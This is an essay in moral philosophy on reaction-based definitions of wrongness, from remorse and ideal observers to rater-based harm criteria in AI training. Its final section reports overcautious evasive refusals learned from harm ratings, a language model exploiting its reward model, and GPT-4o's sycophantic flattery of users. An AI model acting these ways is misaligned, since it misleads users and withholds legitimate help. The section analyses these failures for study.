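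The lorry driver's case raises a problem for Ewing's reply. If remorse need not include a belief that one did wrong, it is hard to distinguish from the driver's pain at having killed a child by accident. That pain seems fitting, so the repaired definition would make his careful driving wrong. Lane (2025) examines a related puzzle about people who do what is right all things considered and still feel distress that seems justified. Some philosophers take this distress as evidence that wrongdoing is sometimes unavoidable, but then an act could be both wrong and right all things considered. A defender of the definition can avoid circularity by leaving the belief in wrongdoing out of remorse, but then needs another way to distinguish remorse from agent-regret.

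Kauppinen (2009), in *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, describes the same difficulty for philosophers who think that moral judgments consist of approval and disapproval. There seems to be no special moral feeling by which to recognise these attitudes. He reports that D'Arms and Jacobson have raised a persuasive version of the problem against Gibbard, and he recommends a return to Hume and Adam Smith.

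McDowell and Wiggins accept that the account is circular but deny that this makes it useless. McDowell compares values with colours. We cannot understand what redness is without referring to how red things look, yet some things really are red, and people can know which. He thinks the comparison fails in one respect, because a red thing merely causes the experience of red, whereas a virtue *merits* the attitude we take to it. Wiggins argues that the "detour through sentiments" can be informative despite the circularity.

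Ludwig Wittgenstein criticized this kind of definition in a conversation in 1949, complaining that Ewing had taken three vague concepts and moulded them together like three lumps of mud into a soft ball. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that it is worth knowing that the concepts have to fit one another.

The circular account does tell us something about wrongness. It implies that a being who could never feel remorse or resentment might learn which acts people call wrong, much as a colour-blind person can learn which fruits people call red, but would not fully understand the word "wrong". It also explains why people try to change one another's feelings when they argue about right and wrong. Someone who wanted to convince Huck might ask him to imagine a stranger selling his own children. If slavery merits the horror Huck would then feel, this would show him something about slavery and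 not just manipulate him.

But Huck does not know what response slavery merits, and the account does not settle that question. Wiggins also ties the merited response to the feelings that people like us are disposed to have, and accepts that there may be no point in telling someone outside our way of life that he ought to respond to a thing as we do. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that Wiggins deliberately left his formula open on whether the object merits the feeling or merely causes it. If "we" are people who hate slavery, Huck's remorse is misplaced, but Miss Watson's neighbours could take "we" to mean themselves and conclude that he was right to feel it. To show that they were mistaken, a defender of the account would have to appeal to what slavery does to people like Jim, or describe conditions in which the neighbours would come to feel differently.

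## The disapproval of an informed and impartial spectator

Miss Watson's neighbours might have felt differently about slavery if they had known what it was like to be Jim and had owned no slaves themselves. Several philosophers have tried to define wrongness by the disapproval people would feel if they were informed and impartial. On this approach, Huck's remorse does not settle whether he did wrong, because he knows only what slave owners taught him.

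### Hume on murder and on distance

In *Of Morals*, the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–1740), Hume begins with people's uncorrected feelings. He asks us to examine a wilful murder and look for the fact we call its vice. We find motives, passions, intentions and thoughts, but no vice until we turn to our own feelings and notice our disapproval. He concludes that someone who calls an act vicious means only that, given their nature, they feel blame when they contemplate it.

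Hume was arguing against people who thought that reason discovers wrongness in the relations between things. He imagined an oak that drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling that eventually overshadows and kills the oak. The sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a man who kills his father does to his father, but nobody blames the sapling. The obvious reply is that the man chose to kill and the sapling did not. Hume answered that the choice is only a different cause of the same relation. This is not very convincing, because his opponent can count the choice as one of the facts that reason discovers.

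Hume saw that people's feelings about one another are too unstable to be what they express when they praise and blame. This separates his view from the theory that Sidgwick and Moore later attacked, on which Anna and Ben merely report different feelings about Ruth, although his conclusion about murder, taken alone, looks like that theory. We sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, yet we praise the same good quality equally in China and in England. Hume says that a master may feel more warmly towards his faithful servant than towards Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, but will not call the servant the more admirable man. We make a similar correction for distance when we judge the size of a house that looks tiny from far away.

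According to Hume, people correct their moral feelings by adopting steady and general points of view. They set aside their own interests and consider how a person's character affects those who regularly deal with him. Hume admits that feelings often fail to follow the correction. For example, a master may still care more about his servant than about Brutus, even after he has changed what he says about them.

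Hume's judge would disapprove of Ruth even though the old man came to no harm, because the judge considers what a character trait usually leads to. A generous man in prison is still virtuous though he can help nobody, and a person who is careless with promises has a vice even when nobody suffers from it.

### Smith and the judge within

Adam Smith gave the spectator a larger role in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He thought we judge another person's anger or grief by imagining ourselves in their situation and seeing whether we would feel the same. In his view, an act deserves punishment if it provokes resentment that every impartial spectator would share. The old man cannot resent what Ruth did, but a spectator can imagine being old, helpless and dependent on a neighbour's word, and resent her act on his behalf.

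Smith used the same procedure for a person's own conduct. When Ruth examines what she did, she divides herself into two people, a judge and a defendant, and tries to see the defendant as a stranger would. This is difficult because people's own interests seem so large to them. Smith describes a humane European who learns that an earthquake has swallowed the whole of China. He expresses his sorrow and sleeps soundly, but he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing a hundred million strangers to save the finger. Smith thought benevolence was too weak to explain this horror. He thought the judge within the man restrains him by reminding him that he is only one of the multitude.

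Smith also distinguished wanting praise from wanting to deserve it. Someone who praises us for something we did not do is praising somebody else. So Ruth should take no comfort when the neighbour thanks her for a month of visits she did not make.

Real spectators can still confuse the judge within. Smith discusses Jean Calas, an innocent merchant of Toulouse whom a French court had executed for murdering his son. Such a man knows that an informed spectator would acquit him, but he may find it hard to trust his own verdict when everyone around him is certain of his guilt. Custom can also mislead a whole society. Smith observed that the ancient Greeks abandoned unwanted infants and even their philosophers defended the practice. An Athenian who consulted his judge within might have found only the opinions of other Athenians. If the imagined spectator is to correct a society as well as an individual,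 someone has to specify what he knows and what he is like.

### Firth's six conditions

*Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), by the American philosopher Roderick Firth, is perhaps the best-known explicit defence of an ideal observer theory, according to the philosopher Jason Kawall. An ideal observer is an imagined spectator whose reactions settle moral questions. On Firth's account, to call an act wrong is to say that any such observer would react to it in a certain negative way. The theory does not require such an observer to exist, just as we can say how a ball would roll on a perfectly smooth table even if there is no such table.

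Firth chose his conditions by considering why people ordinarily reject someone as a judge. Suppose a doctor tells a woman with about six weeks to live that her scan shows nothing serious. Her son has begged the doctor to spare her, and the doctor hates giving bad news. The woman had been thinking of visiting a sister she quarrelled with years ago, but now decides to wait until spring. She dies in the fifth week, cheerful and grateful to the doctor.

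| The ideal observer is | This means that he | In the doctor's case, he |
|---|---|---|
| omniscient about non-moral facts | knows everything except what is right or wrong | knows about the sister, and what the woman would have done with the truth |
| omnipercipient | imagines every experience involved as vividly as if he were having it | imagines both the woman's calm and the sister's grief |
| disinterested | wants nothing for any particular person or group | does not side with the doctor, the son or the medical profession |
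| dispassionate | has no emotions, such as jealousy or personal affection, that attach to particular people | does not excuse the doctor because he likes him |
| consistent | reacts in the same way to acts of the same kind | condemns the same lie from any other doctor in the same circumstances |
| otherwise normal | has the psychology of an ordinary human being | can be pained or angered by what he sees |

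The conditions disqualify everyone involved. The woman approves of the doctor because she does not know he lied, the son cares more about his mother than about other patients, and the doctor is relieved to have avoided an unpleasant conversation. But we cannot infer from the conditions what the ideal observer would feel. He would probably disapprove, because the lie deprived the woman of her last chance to see her sister. If she had told a nurse that she never wanted to hear bad news, he might not disapprove. The theory plausibly explains why this fact would matter, but anyone who wants a verdict has to predict the observer's reaction.

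It also lets Anna and Ben genuinely disagree about the doctor, because the observer is the same whoever is speaking. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth on this ground.

### Whether a bad smell makes people harsher

Passing moods do not affect Firth's observer. Some psychologists have claimed that such moods strongly affect ordinary people, and that feelings unrelated to an act can change how wrong it seems. If so, actual disapproval would need a lot of correction before it could serve as a criterion.

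Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* that disgust is useful for testing whether emotions influence moral judgment, because a smell can disgust people without making them think anyone has done wrong. Anger is less suitable because people usually get angry when they think someone has done wrong, so it already contains a moral judgment.

*Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, 2008) reports four experiments of this kind. In the first, some participants judged four imaginary acts, including sex between first cousins, in a place that had been sprayed with "fart spray". In the others, some participants worked at a filthy desk, wrote about a disgusting experience, or watched a scene with a revolting toilet from the film *Trainspotting*. People in the disgusting conditions gave harsher ratings on average.

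The differences were small. May (2014), in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*, points out that the average rating in the first experiment was 3.75 without the smell, 3.15 with a mild smell and 3.18 with a strong one, on a seven-point scale where lower numbers are harsher. All three averages are on the disapproving side of the midpoint, so there is no sign that the smell turned approval into condemnation. The mild smell detectably affected judgments of two of the four acts, and the strong smell only one. In the last three experiments, the effect appeared only in people who said they were especially aware of their bodies.

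In an earlier study, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word, such as "often", and then described a student called Dan who picks discussion topics that will interest both staff and students. On a scale from 0 (not at all wrong) to 100 (extremely wrong), disgust raised the average rating of Dan's conduct from 2.7 to 14. As May says, most of the disgusted participants still seem to have thought that Dan did nothing wrong. Some of them did write that he seemed to be up to something, and several philosophers took this to show that disgust alone can make people condemn an innocent act.

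Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments, many of them unpublished. Disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 of a standard deviation on average. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53% of the time. The average effect was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish when they found an effect. When Landy and Goodwin corrected the published results for this bias, the estimate fell to −0.01.

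Their analysis left open the possibility that disgusting tastes and smells have a stronger influence than other kinds of disgust. This idea came largely from an experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011), in which 57 students drank something bitter, something sweet or water before rating six acts. The bitter drink made judgments harsher by more than a standard deviation, which is a very large effect. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in eleven studies with 1,137 participants, reported in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*. Participants found the bitter drink disgusting, rating it 5.8 out of 7, but the average wrongness ratings were similar across the three groups, at 70.7 out of 100 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet one.

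One of their analyses did find that the bitter drink made judgments harsher than water did, especially among people who had not guessed the study's purpose. Those people's ratings averaged about 72 after the bitter drink and 68 after water. But their ratings also averaged 72 after fruit punch, so disgust is unlikely to be the reason for the difference.

This repeated the drinking experiment, not Schnall's. Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, came closer to testing her results. With 1,412 participants, they found no direct effect of disgust on the severity of judgments, and no sign that it affected people who were more aware of their bodies. Schnall and two colleagues had also reported the reverse effect, that feeling clean makes people more lenient, with effects of 0.60 and 0.85 standard deviations in two experiments of about 40 people each. In much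 larger samples, *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* reports effects of 0.01 in both cases.

The question is not fully settled, as Schnall's laboratory maintains on the University of Cambridge's *Emotions and Morality* page that other researchers have replicated and extended the original finding. Even if disgust does not make moral judgments harsher, some other unpleasant feeling might. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge various offences with a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water judged most harshly.

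Still, the best estimate is that an irrelevant feeling of disgust changes moral disapproval very little. This helps the case for using ordinary people's disapproval as evidence, but it concerns only one of the faults that Firth's conditions exclude. The order in which people read the trolley cases had a much larger effect, and it has nothing to do with passion. Ignorance can have a larger effect than either, as with the dying woman, who was calm when she approved of what her doctor had told her.

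The results are a bigger problem for philosophers such as Prinz, who argued partly from these experiments that an emotion is enough to produce a moral judgment. May thinks the results give little support to this kind of sentimentalism. They are less of a problem for Hume, because he identified moral feelings by their cause and had no reason to expect a smell to produce them.

### The comparison with colour

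Firth's theory makes wrongness a response-dependent property, and philosophers usually explain such properties by comparing them with colour, as Hume did. On one common view, a tomato is red if and only if it would look red to people with normal eyesight in daylight, so it is still red in a dark cupboard. It may look brown under a street lamp, but those are the wrong conditions. A colour-blind person who denies that it is red is mistaken. Similarly, Ruth's broken promise can be wrong when nobody knows about it, and her neighbour can be mistaken about her.

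In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis gave an account of this kind for value in general. Roughly, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then had to say what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. For Lewis, valuing something is wanting to want it, and conditions are ideal when a person imagines the thing as fully as possible. Firth also required vivid imagination, but he required complete knowledge as well.

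An account of value is not by itself an account of wrongness. We may all wish a doctor had a warmer manner without thinking his manner is wrong. Michael Smith (1989) offered a theory of rightness in the same symposium and said that such a theory is best derived from a theory of value together with other things.

The comparison with colour creates a problem when people's dispositions change. Suppose a virus alters everyone's eyes so that ripe tomatoes look green. It matters little whether we say that tomatoes have turned green or that they are still red but nobody can see it any more. But suppose a drug in the water supply makes everyone enjoy watching animals suffer. An observer who had drunk the water could know every fact about a burning cat, imagine its pain vividly, have no personal interest in the matter, and be delighted. His reaction would also be normal, since everyone else would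 share it. If wrongness depends on the reactions people have at the time, burning cats would no longer be wrong.

The usual remedy is the same as in the case where people come to approve of slavery, which is to count only the reactions people are disposed to have now. Cruelty would then still be wrong even if someone drugged the water supply so that people stopped disapproving of it.

But this does not show that our dispositions are any better than those of the drugged people. They could adopt the same remedy and tie the word "wrong" to *their* dispositions. Their statement "Burning cats is not wrong" and our statement that it is wrong would then both be true, so the two groups would not be contradicting each other, which is the fault that Sidgwick and Moore found in simpler theories. Miss Watson's neighbours could also use the remedy, and if their reactions under ideal conditions would still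 favour slavery, the remedy would protect their error from later correction. Vallentyne also objects that, once we fix the reactions in this way, they may only identify the feature that makes acts wrong.

A defender can answer that the neighbours would not favour slavery under ideal conditions. If all human beings would react alike once they were informed and impartial, only imaginary creatures would disagree with us, and perhaps we can accept that.

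### Two ideal observers who disagree

Richard Brandt, an American philosopher who adopted a version of the ideal observer theory in his own early work, objected in 1955 that two people could satisfy all of Firth's conditions and still react differently to the same act, because knowledge and impartiality do not remove every effect of temperament and upbringing. One ideal observer of the doctor's lie might care most about the woman's peaceful last weeks, while another, equally informed and impartial, might care most about the decision the doctor took away from her.

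Brandt had evidence from his own research among the Hopi in Arizona. He reported that Hopi children sometimes caught small birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and that adults did not object. He looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference between their attitude and his own, such as the belief that birds do not feel pain, but found none.

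This suggests that Brandt is right but does not prove it. Neither Brandt nor the Hopi adults were imagining the bird's experience as vividly as their own. A person can know that an animal is in pain without giving it much thought, as many people do when they eat meat. Firth therefore required omnipercipience as well as knowledge, and a defender can predict that anyone who felt what the bird felt would stop the game. The prediction is plausible for the birds but less plausible for the doctor, since an observer who vividly imagines both the woman's calm and her lost chance would still not know how to weigh one against the other.

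If ideal observers disagree about the lie, Firth's formula makes it neither wrong nor right. Vallentyne was willing to accept a few such gaps, but if Brandt is right there may be many, perhaps on most of the questions people argue about.

One could instead say that the lie is wrong relative to one kind of ideal observer but not another. This keeps the theory but gives up what Firth called its absolutism, and Anna and Ben may again mean different things by "wrong". The remaining option is to add conditions until all ideal observers agree. If we add that the observer must respect a patient's right to the truth, they will all condemn the doctor, but only because that condition already settles the question.

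### How anyone could know what the observer feels

Even if all ideal observers agreed, we might have no way of finding out what they think, since we have no access to a being who knows every non-moral fact and feels every experience at once. Such a being may not even be capable of being normal in other respects, as Firth requires. Someone who felt all the pain in the world as vividly as his own might be too overwhelmed to disapprove of anything, or might find a doctor's lie too trivial to notice.

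A defender can reply that the theory is about what makes an act wrong, not about how to detect it. We can also use the ideal observer without knowing everything about him. The doctor can ask whether he would still approve of his lie if he did not fear the conversation, or if the patient's son were a stranger instead of someone standing in front of him. If his approval disappears whenever he sets aside one of his biases, he has a reason to distrust it.

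This method is sensible but can lead people astray, because learning some of the missing facts does not always bring one closer to the right reaction. Suppose the doctor learns from a nurse that the woman once said she would rather not know, and he becomes more confident that the lie was kind. He does not learn that she was talking about a hereditary disease, thirty years earlier, and has since told her friends the opposite. His reaction is now further from that of someone who knows everything than it was before he heard from the nurse.

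Hume's general point of view is much easier to occupy than Firth's. It requires a person to put aside his own interests and consider how a trait affects the people around those who have it, which most adults can do fairly well. But a judge who relies on what is generally true may overlook the unusual facts of a case. Hume's judge can be wrong because he can be a real person, and we cannot consult Firth's infallible judge instead.

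### Whether the conditions contain a moral judgment

Firth tried to avoid circularity by making his observer omniscient only about non-moral facts. If the observer already knew that lying to patients was wrong, his disapproval would not explain why it was wrong. But disapproval ordinarily includes the judgment that an act was wrong, so Firth's definition could be circular in the same way as the remorse definition. Firth's defenders would probably do best to follow Hume and Westermarck, who tried to identify moral feelings without using the word "wrong".

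Critics also suspect that choosing the conditions is itself a moral choice. Someone who believes that loyalty to family comes first may ask why a spectator with no family should have any authority over her. This objection is partly confused, because an observer who favours nobody can still approve of parents who favour their own children, provided he approves of it in every parent. He might even admire the son for putting his mother's peace of mind before everything else, and still condemn the doctor, whose duties are different.

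But the critic's point may be that only someone who already values impartiality would think of consulting an impartial observer. Firth could answer that he found the condition in practice, since people everywhere reject a judge who has been bribed or is a party to the dispute. Disinterest is also a psychological condition. We can find out whether someone has a stake in a case without first knowing who is in the right, so the definition is not circular even if a moral conviction led Firth to choose it. This seems to be a good reply to the charge of circularity, but it gives someone who rejects that conviction no reason to care about the observer's verdict.

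The word "normal" is harder to defend. If it means "typical", then whatever most people are like counts as normal, even if they have drunk the drugged water. If it means "healthy", a defender has to explain why an observer who enjoys cruelty is ill, without saying that he is ill because he enjoys what is wrong. The defender could drop the condition and allow observers with any possible psychology, but then some ideal observer would almost certainly approve of the murder with which Hume began.

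## Rater disapproval as the definition of harmful AI output

AI developers cannot consult an ideal observer, so many of them have consulted ordinary people instead. A language model, a program that writes text in reply to what a user types, can answer the same request in countless ways, and its developer has to decide which answers it should avoid. In 2022 Anthropic, an American AI company, trained a model to avoid harmful answers by paying raters to say which of two answers was more harmful. If nothing else determines what counts as harmful, this procedure amounts to a reaction-based criterion:

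> An output is harmful if and only if the raters would judge it harmful.

Few developers would accept rater disapproval as the definition of harmful output. But training on ratings pushes a model to behave as if that definition were true, because it rewards the model for whatever the raters prefer.

### Anthropic's raters in 2022

Most of the raters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) worked through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and the rest through the freelancing site Upwork. Anthropic gave regular work to a core group of about thirty, but for the harm task it mainly used a larger pool. It chose the core group by how well they wrote, guessing that people who held interesting conversations would also be good judges. It did not select anyone for agreeing with other raters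 or with its researchers.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 people, all in the United States, took part in the harm task. About 50 of them produced about 80% of the conversations. Of the 115 who answered a survey, 94 were white, none was under 25 and two were 65 or older. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations.

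The workers' job was to make the assistant misbehave, a practice developers call red-teaming. They might ask for help with a bank robbery or try to provoke abusive language. At each turn they saw two possible responses, picked the more harmful one and continued the conversation from there. Anthropic collected about 44,000 of these choices.

Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful", because they considered the concept complex and subjective, and left its meaning largely to the workers. Staff did discuss difficult cases with the core group of workers, and one message suggested treating confident mistakes about important matters as harmful. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) later sorted the workers' prompts by topic and found that most workers had taken "harmful" to mean racist, violent or illegal. A few prompts, such as a question about whether time only flows forward, had no obvious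 connection with harm.

In about 320 comparisons covering both helpfulness and harm, the workers and Anthropic's researchers chose the same response about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor. To study harm alone, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations and rate how far each worker had succeeded in making the assistant say something bad. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Among the reviewers and the original worker, kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker.

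Bai and colleagues called the 63% figure poor. That would be odd if the workers' choices defined harm, since the researchers would then have been mistaken whenever they disagreed with the workers. The researchers treated the ratings as something that could be wrong, because they looked for ways to measure the quality of the workers' judgments and banned a few workers who did very bad work. Their stated aim was to test a training method, and they openly avoided the question of how an AI system ought to behave.

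### From choices to scores

Anthropic used the choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. Let h be a response's harm score. The reward model assumes that

> P(A judged worse than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h_A − h_B)))

Bai and colleagues gave higher scores to better responses, so their score corresponds to −h, but the formula is otherwise the same.

Suppose a man asks how to read his girlfriend's messages without her knowing. Response A explains how to install a hidden app on her phone, while response B declines and suggests he talk to her. If h_A is 1.4 and h_B is −0.6, the difference is 2, and the reward model predicts that a rater would pick A as more harmful with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

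Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices more probable. The usual penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave it. If a rater picks A, as expected, the penalty is 0.13. If the rater picks B, it is 2.13, and training moves the two scores closer together. If 95 raters in 100 picked A, the scores would settle ln(95/5), or about 2.9, apart. But in Anthropic's data, only the worker having the conversation judged each pair, so the reward model had to generalise from thousands of loosely similar pairs.

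The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so no score marks the boundary between harmless and harmful responses. A rater can say which of two lentil soup recipes is worse, though both are harmless, and the better of two sets of instructions for making poison is still harmful. (Anthropic discarded choices in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, which would remove many pairs like the soup recipes.) The raters' comparisons only rank outputs, so somebody still has to choose the cut-off that a criterion of harm needs.

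A large difference in score also doesn't have to mean a large difference in harm, because the scores reflect how predictable the raters' choices are. If 95 raters in 100 think a sentence is more harmful with a mild insult than without it, the two versions' scores differ by 2.9, which is more than the difference between the spying instructions and the refusal. Anthropic asked workers how strongly they preferred one response to the other, but gave every choice it kept the same weight.

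In the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers call the whole method reinforcement learning from human feedback. If harm were the only consideration, the reward in Anthropic's version would be

> reward = −h − 0.001 × D

where D measures how far the language model has moved from its original behaviour. D was typically below 100, so the penalty for changing was less than 0.1, while in the example declining earns 2 points more than explaining the app. Bai and colleagues admitted that there was "no good reason" to use the score directly as the reward, except that earlier researchers had done so and it was simple. They thought it might be better to punish very bad responses more heavily.

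The researchers also tested what happens when a language model is trained heavily to raise its scores. They split their data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained a language model to score well on one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the one used in training began to give higher scores than the other. The language model was exploiting peculiarities of that reward model, and its responses were improving less than the scores suggested.

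Training on harm scores also caused a simpler problem. At one stage, many of the trained models recommended therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explained that a reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a harmful request and is easy to learn. They would have preferred the model to explain what was wrong with the request and perhaps talk the user out of it, as a hostage negotiator might. But the workers had always picked the more harmful response and continued from there, so the data contained few good answers to people who intended harm. The model therefore learned from disapproval what to avoid, but very little about what to do instead.

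### Asking for a reaction or applying a rule

A rater who reads a joke about a religion can be asked whether she personally finds it hateful, or whether it breaks a written rule against attacking people for their beliefs. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. They argue that anyone who collects ratings should deliberately choose between them. Descriptive ratings are useful for finding out what people believe, and prescriptive ratings for training a system to apply a single policy, such as Facebook's guidelines for its moderators.

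They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of twenty people:

| What the raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

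Disapproval defines harm only in the descriptive task. A rater who applies a rule may think a post harmless and still mark it as a violation. If she misapplies the rule, someone can correct her by pointing to it. In a descriptive task, she can misread the post or press the wrong button, but she can hardly be mistaken about how she feels. So when two raters disagree, their answers alone don't show whether either made an error.

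The high agreement in the second group shows that the guidelines were clear, but not that they were right, since twenty people could apply a Missouri law about runaway slaves just as consistently.

Anthropic's 2022 task was closer to the descriptive kind. It asked which response was more harmful, rather than which one the worker personally minded more, but the third group's results suggest that such a difference in wording matters little. Those raters were asked about criteria and given a short definition, yet they agreed no more than the people who simply reported their feelings, and the posts they disagreed about were not systematically different. Without detailed instructions, they seem to have relied on their own opinions.

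Some raters may have no settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that harm ratings for dangerous requests with the same meaning differed by as much as 100 points depending on the wording. It argues that raters were responding to conspicuous words rather than to how much harm the request could do. Similarly, the order in which philosophers consider trolley cases affects their verdicts. This is a problem for defining harm by ratings, because rephrasing a request would then make it more or less harmful even if its meaning stayed the same.

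### Written principles and AI feedback

By December 2022, Anthropic had tried training a model without any human ratings of harm. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced those ratings with about ten written principles, called a constitution, because the earlier raters had rewarded evasive answers and changing the goal of training meant collecting new ratings. Another reason was that nobody could read tens of thousands of choices and work out what the raters collectively wanted, whereas anyone can read ten principles and object to one.

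The method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. Anthropic then instructs it to identify ways in which its answer was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" and to rewrite the answer accordingly, and trains it on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, a model compares two responses and picks the one that better satisfies one of the principles. These choices train a reward model, much as the raters' choices had. Anthropic continued to use human ratings for helpfulness.

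It also used human raters to judge the result. They preferred the new model to models trained on the earlier harm ratings, but Anthropic had told them to choose the less evasive of two responses when both were equally harmless. The raters were therefore partly applying a rule, which Anthropic had introduced because it thought earlier raters had favored evasive responses too much.

The principles do not define harm either. An instruction to look for anything "harmful" or "unethical" is useful only to a model that can already apply those words, which it learned to do from text that people wrote. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a somewhat more specific prompt, in which a model must judge whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, helps with a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice carelessly. But the prompt also calls for the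 model's "overall judgement". The model must answer yes or no, so the prompt at least produces a verdict on each response rather than a ranking.

Since then, developers have relied more on written documents. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) lists the signals the company used to reward its models: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they agree with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. User approval was one signal among several. OpenAI says the signals' relative weights shape the models' behaviour, but the article does not disclose the weights.

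Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. According to *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic had paid people to do this ranking in 2022. Azar reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) that the new version gives reasons instead of only listing principles, although it also contains some absolute prohibitions, including one on helping with bioweapons. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution.

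By explaining the constitution's rules, the developers imply an answer to the Euthyphro question. They imply that they forbid certain outputs because those outputs are harmful, and that a rule could be mistaken. If help with bioweapons were harmful only because the constitution forbade it, they wouldn't need to give any further reason. A rater who can say why she picked one response as worse implies the same about her judgment. In both cases the reasons concern what the output might do to people, not anyone's disapproval.

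### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT was using. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made things worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment. The episode therefore does not show that the ratings alone would have caused the problem.

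Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

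Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy. But OpenAI had no test for that rule that could have stopped the release, whereas user approval was easy to count.

Some of the approval was also misinformed, like the neighbour's thanks to Ruth. A user may be grateful for praise that his business plan does not deserve. He can immediately judge how pleasant the answer is, but may discover only months later that the plan was bad. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

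A thumbs-down is better evidence than a thumbs-up. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is plausible, since people seldom complain about an answer for no reason. But a flattered user has no complaint, so the developer can learn little from the absence of a thumbs-down.

Human reactions can still be useful, since the warning OpenAI ignored was also a human reaction. The testers could not measure what bothered them, but they had spent a lot of time with earlier models, they knew the Model Spec well, and the model was not flattering them about their own lives. Their warning offers modest support for relying on trained judgment. OpenAI has since said that it will let such impressions block a release even when quantitative results are good.

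### Remorse and ratings compared

Remorse and ratings can both steer behaviour away from certain acts, but the people who react are in very different positions.

| | Remorse | Rater disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| Who reacts | The person who acted | A paid stranger, who in Anthropic's task had provoked the output |
| When | After the act, sometimes for years | During the conversation, before anyone has acted on the output |
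| To what | Her own act, including her reasons for it | The text of two responses |
| At what cost | Pain, and often a need to make amends | Some unpleasant reading, for which the developer pays |

Remorse hurts, so people have a motive to avoid it. Ruth can do so by telling herself that the old man does not know who visits him. A rater has no such motive to excuse the assistant, and so comes closer than Ruth does to the disinterest Firth required. But a rater also loses nothing by choosing carelessly, and if he is paid by the task, he earns more by choosing quickly. Ganguli and colleagues found workers who reused a template, repeatedly asking for an insulting term that began with a given letter.

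To limit distress, Anthropic warned raters about upsetting material and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance, and the people who reviewed finished conversations could skip any they did not want to read. In surveys, these reviewers reported few negative emotions, and some said informally that the work was fun. Their reports show that a rating need not involve felt disapproval. The workers who wrote the conversations had been trying to make the assistant say something terrible, so they may well have been pleased with the response they picked as more harmful. In early trials, Anthropic asked workers to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the *least* harmful response, and some of them found this confusing.

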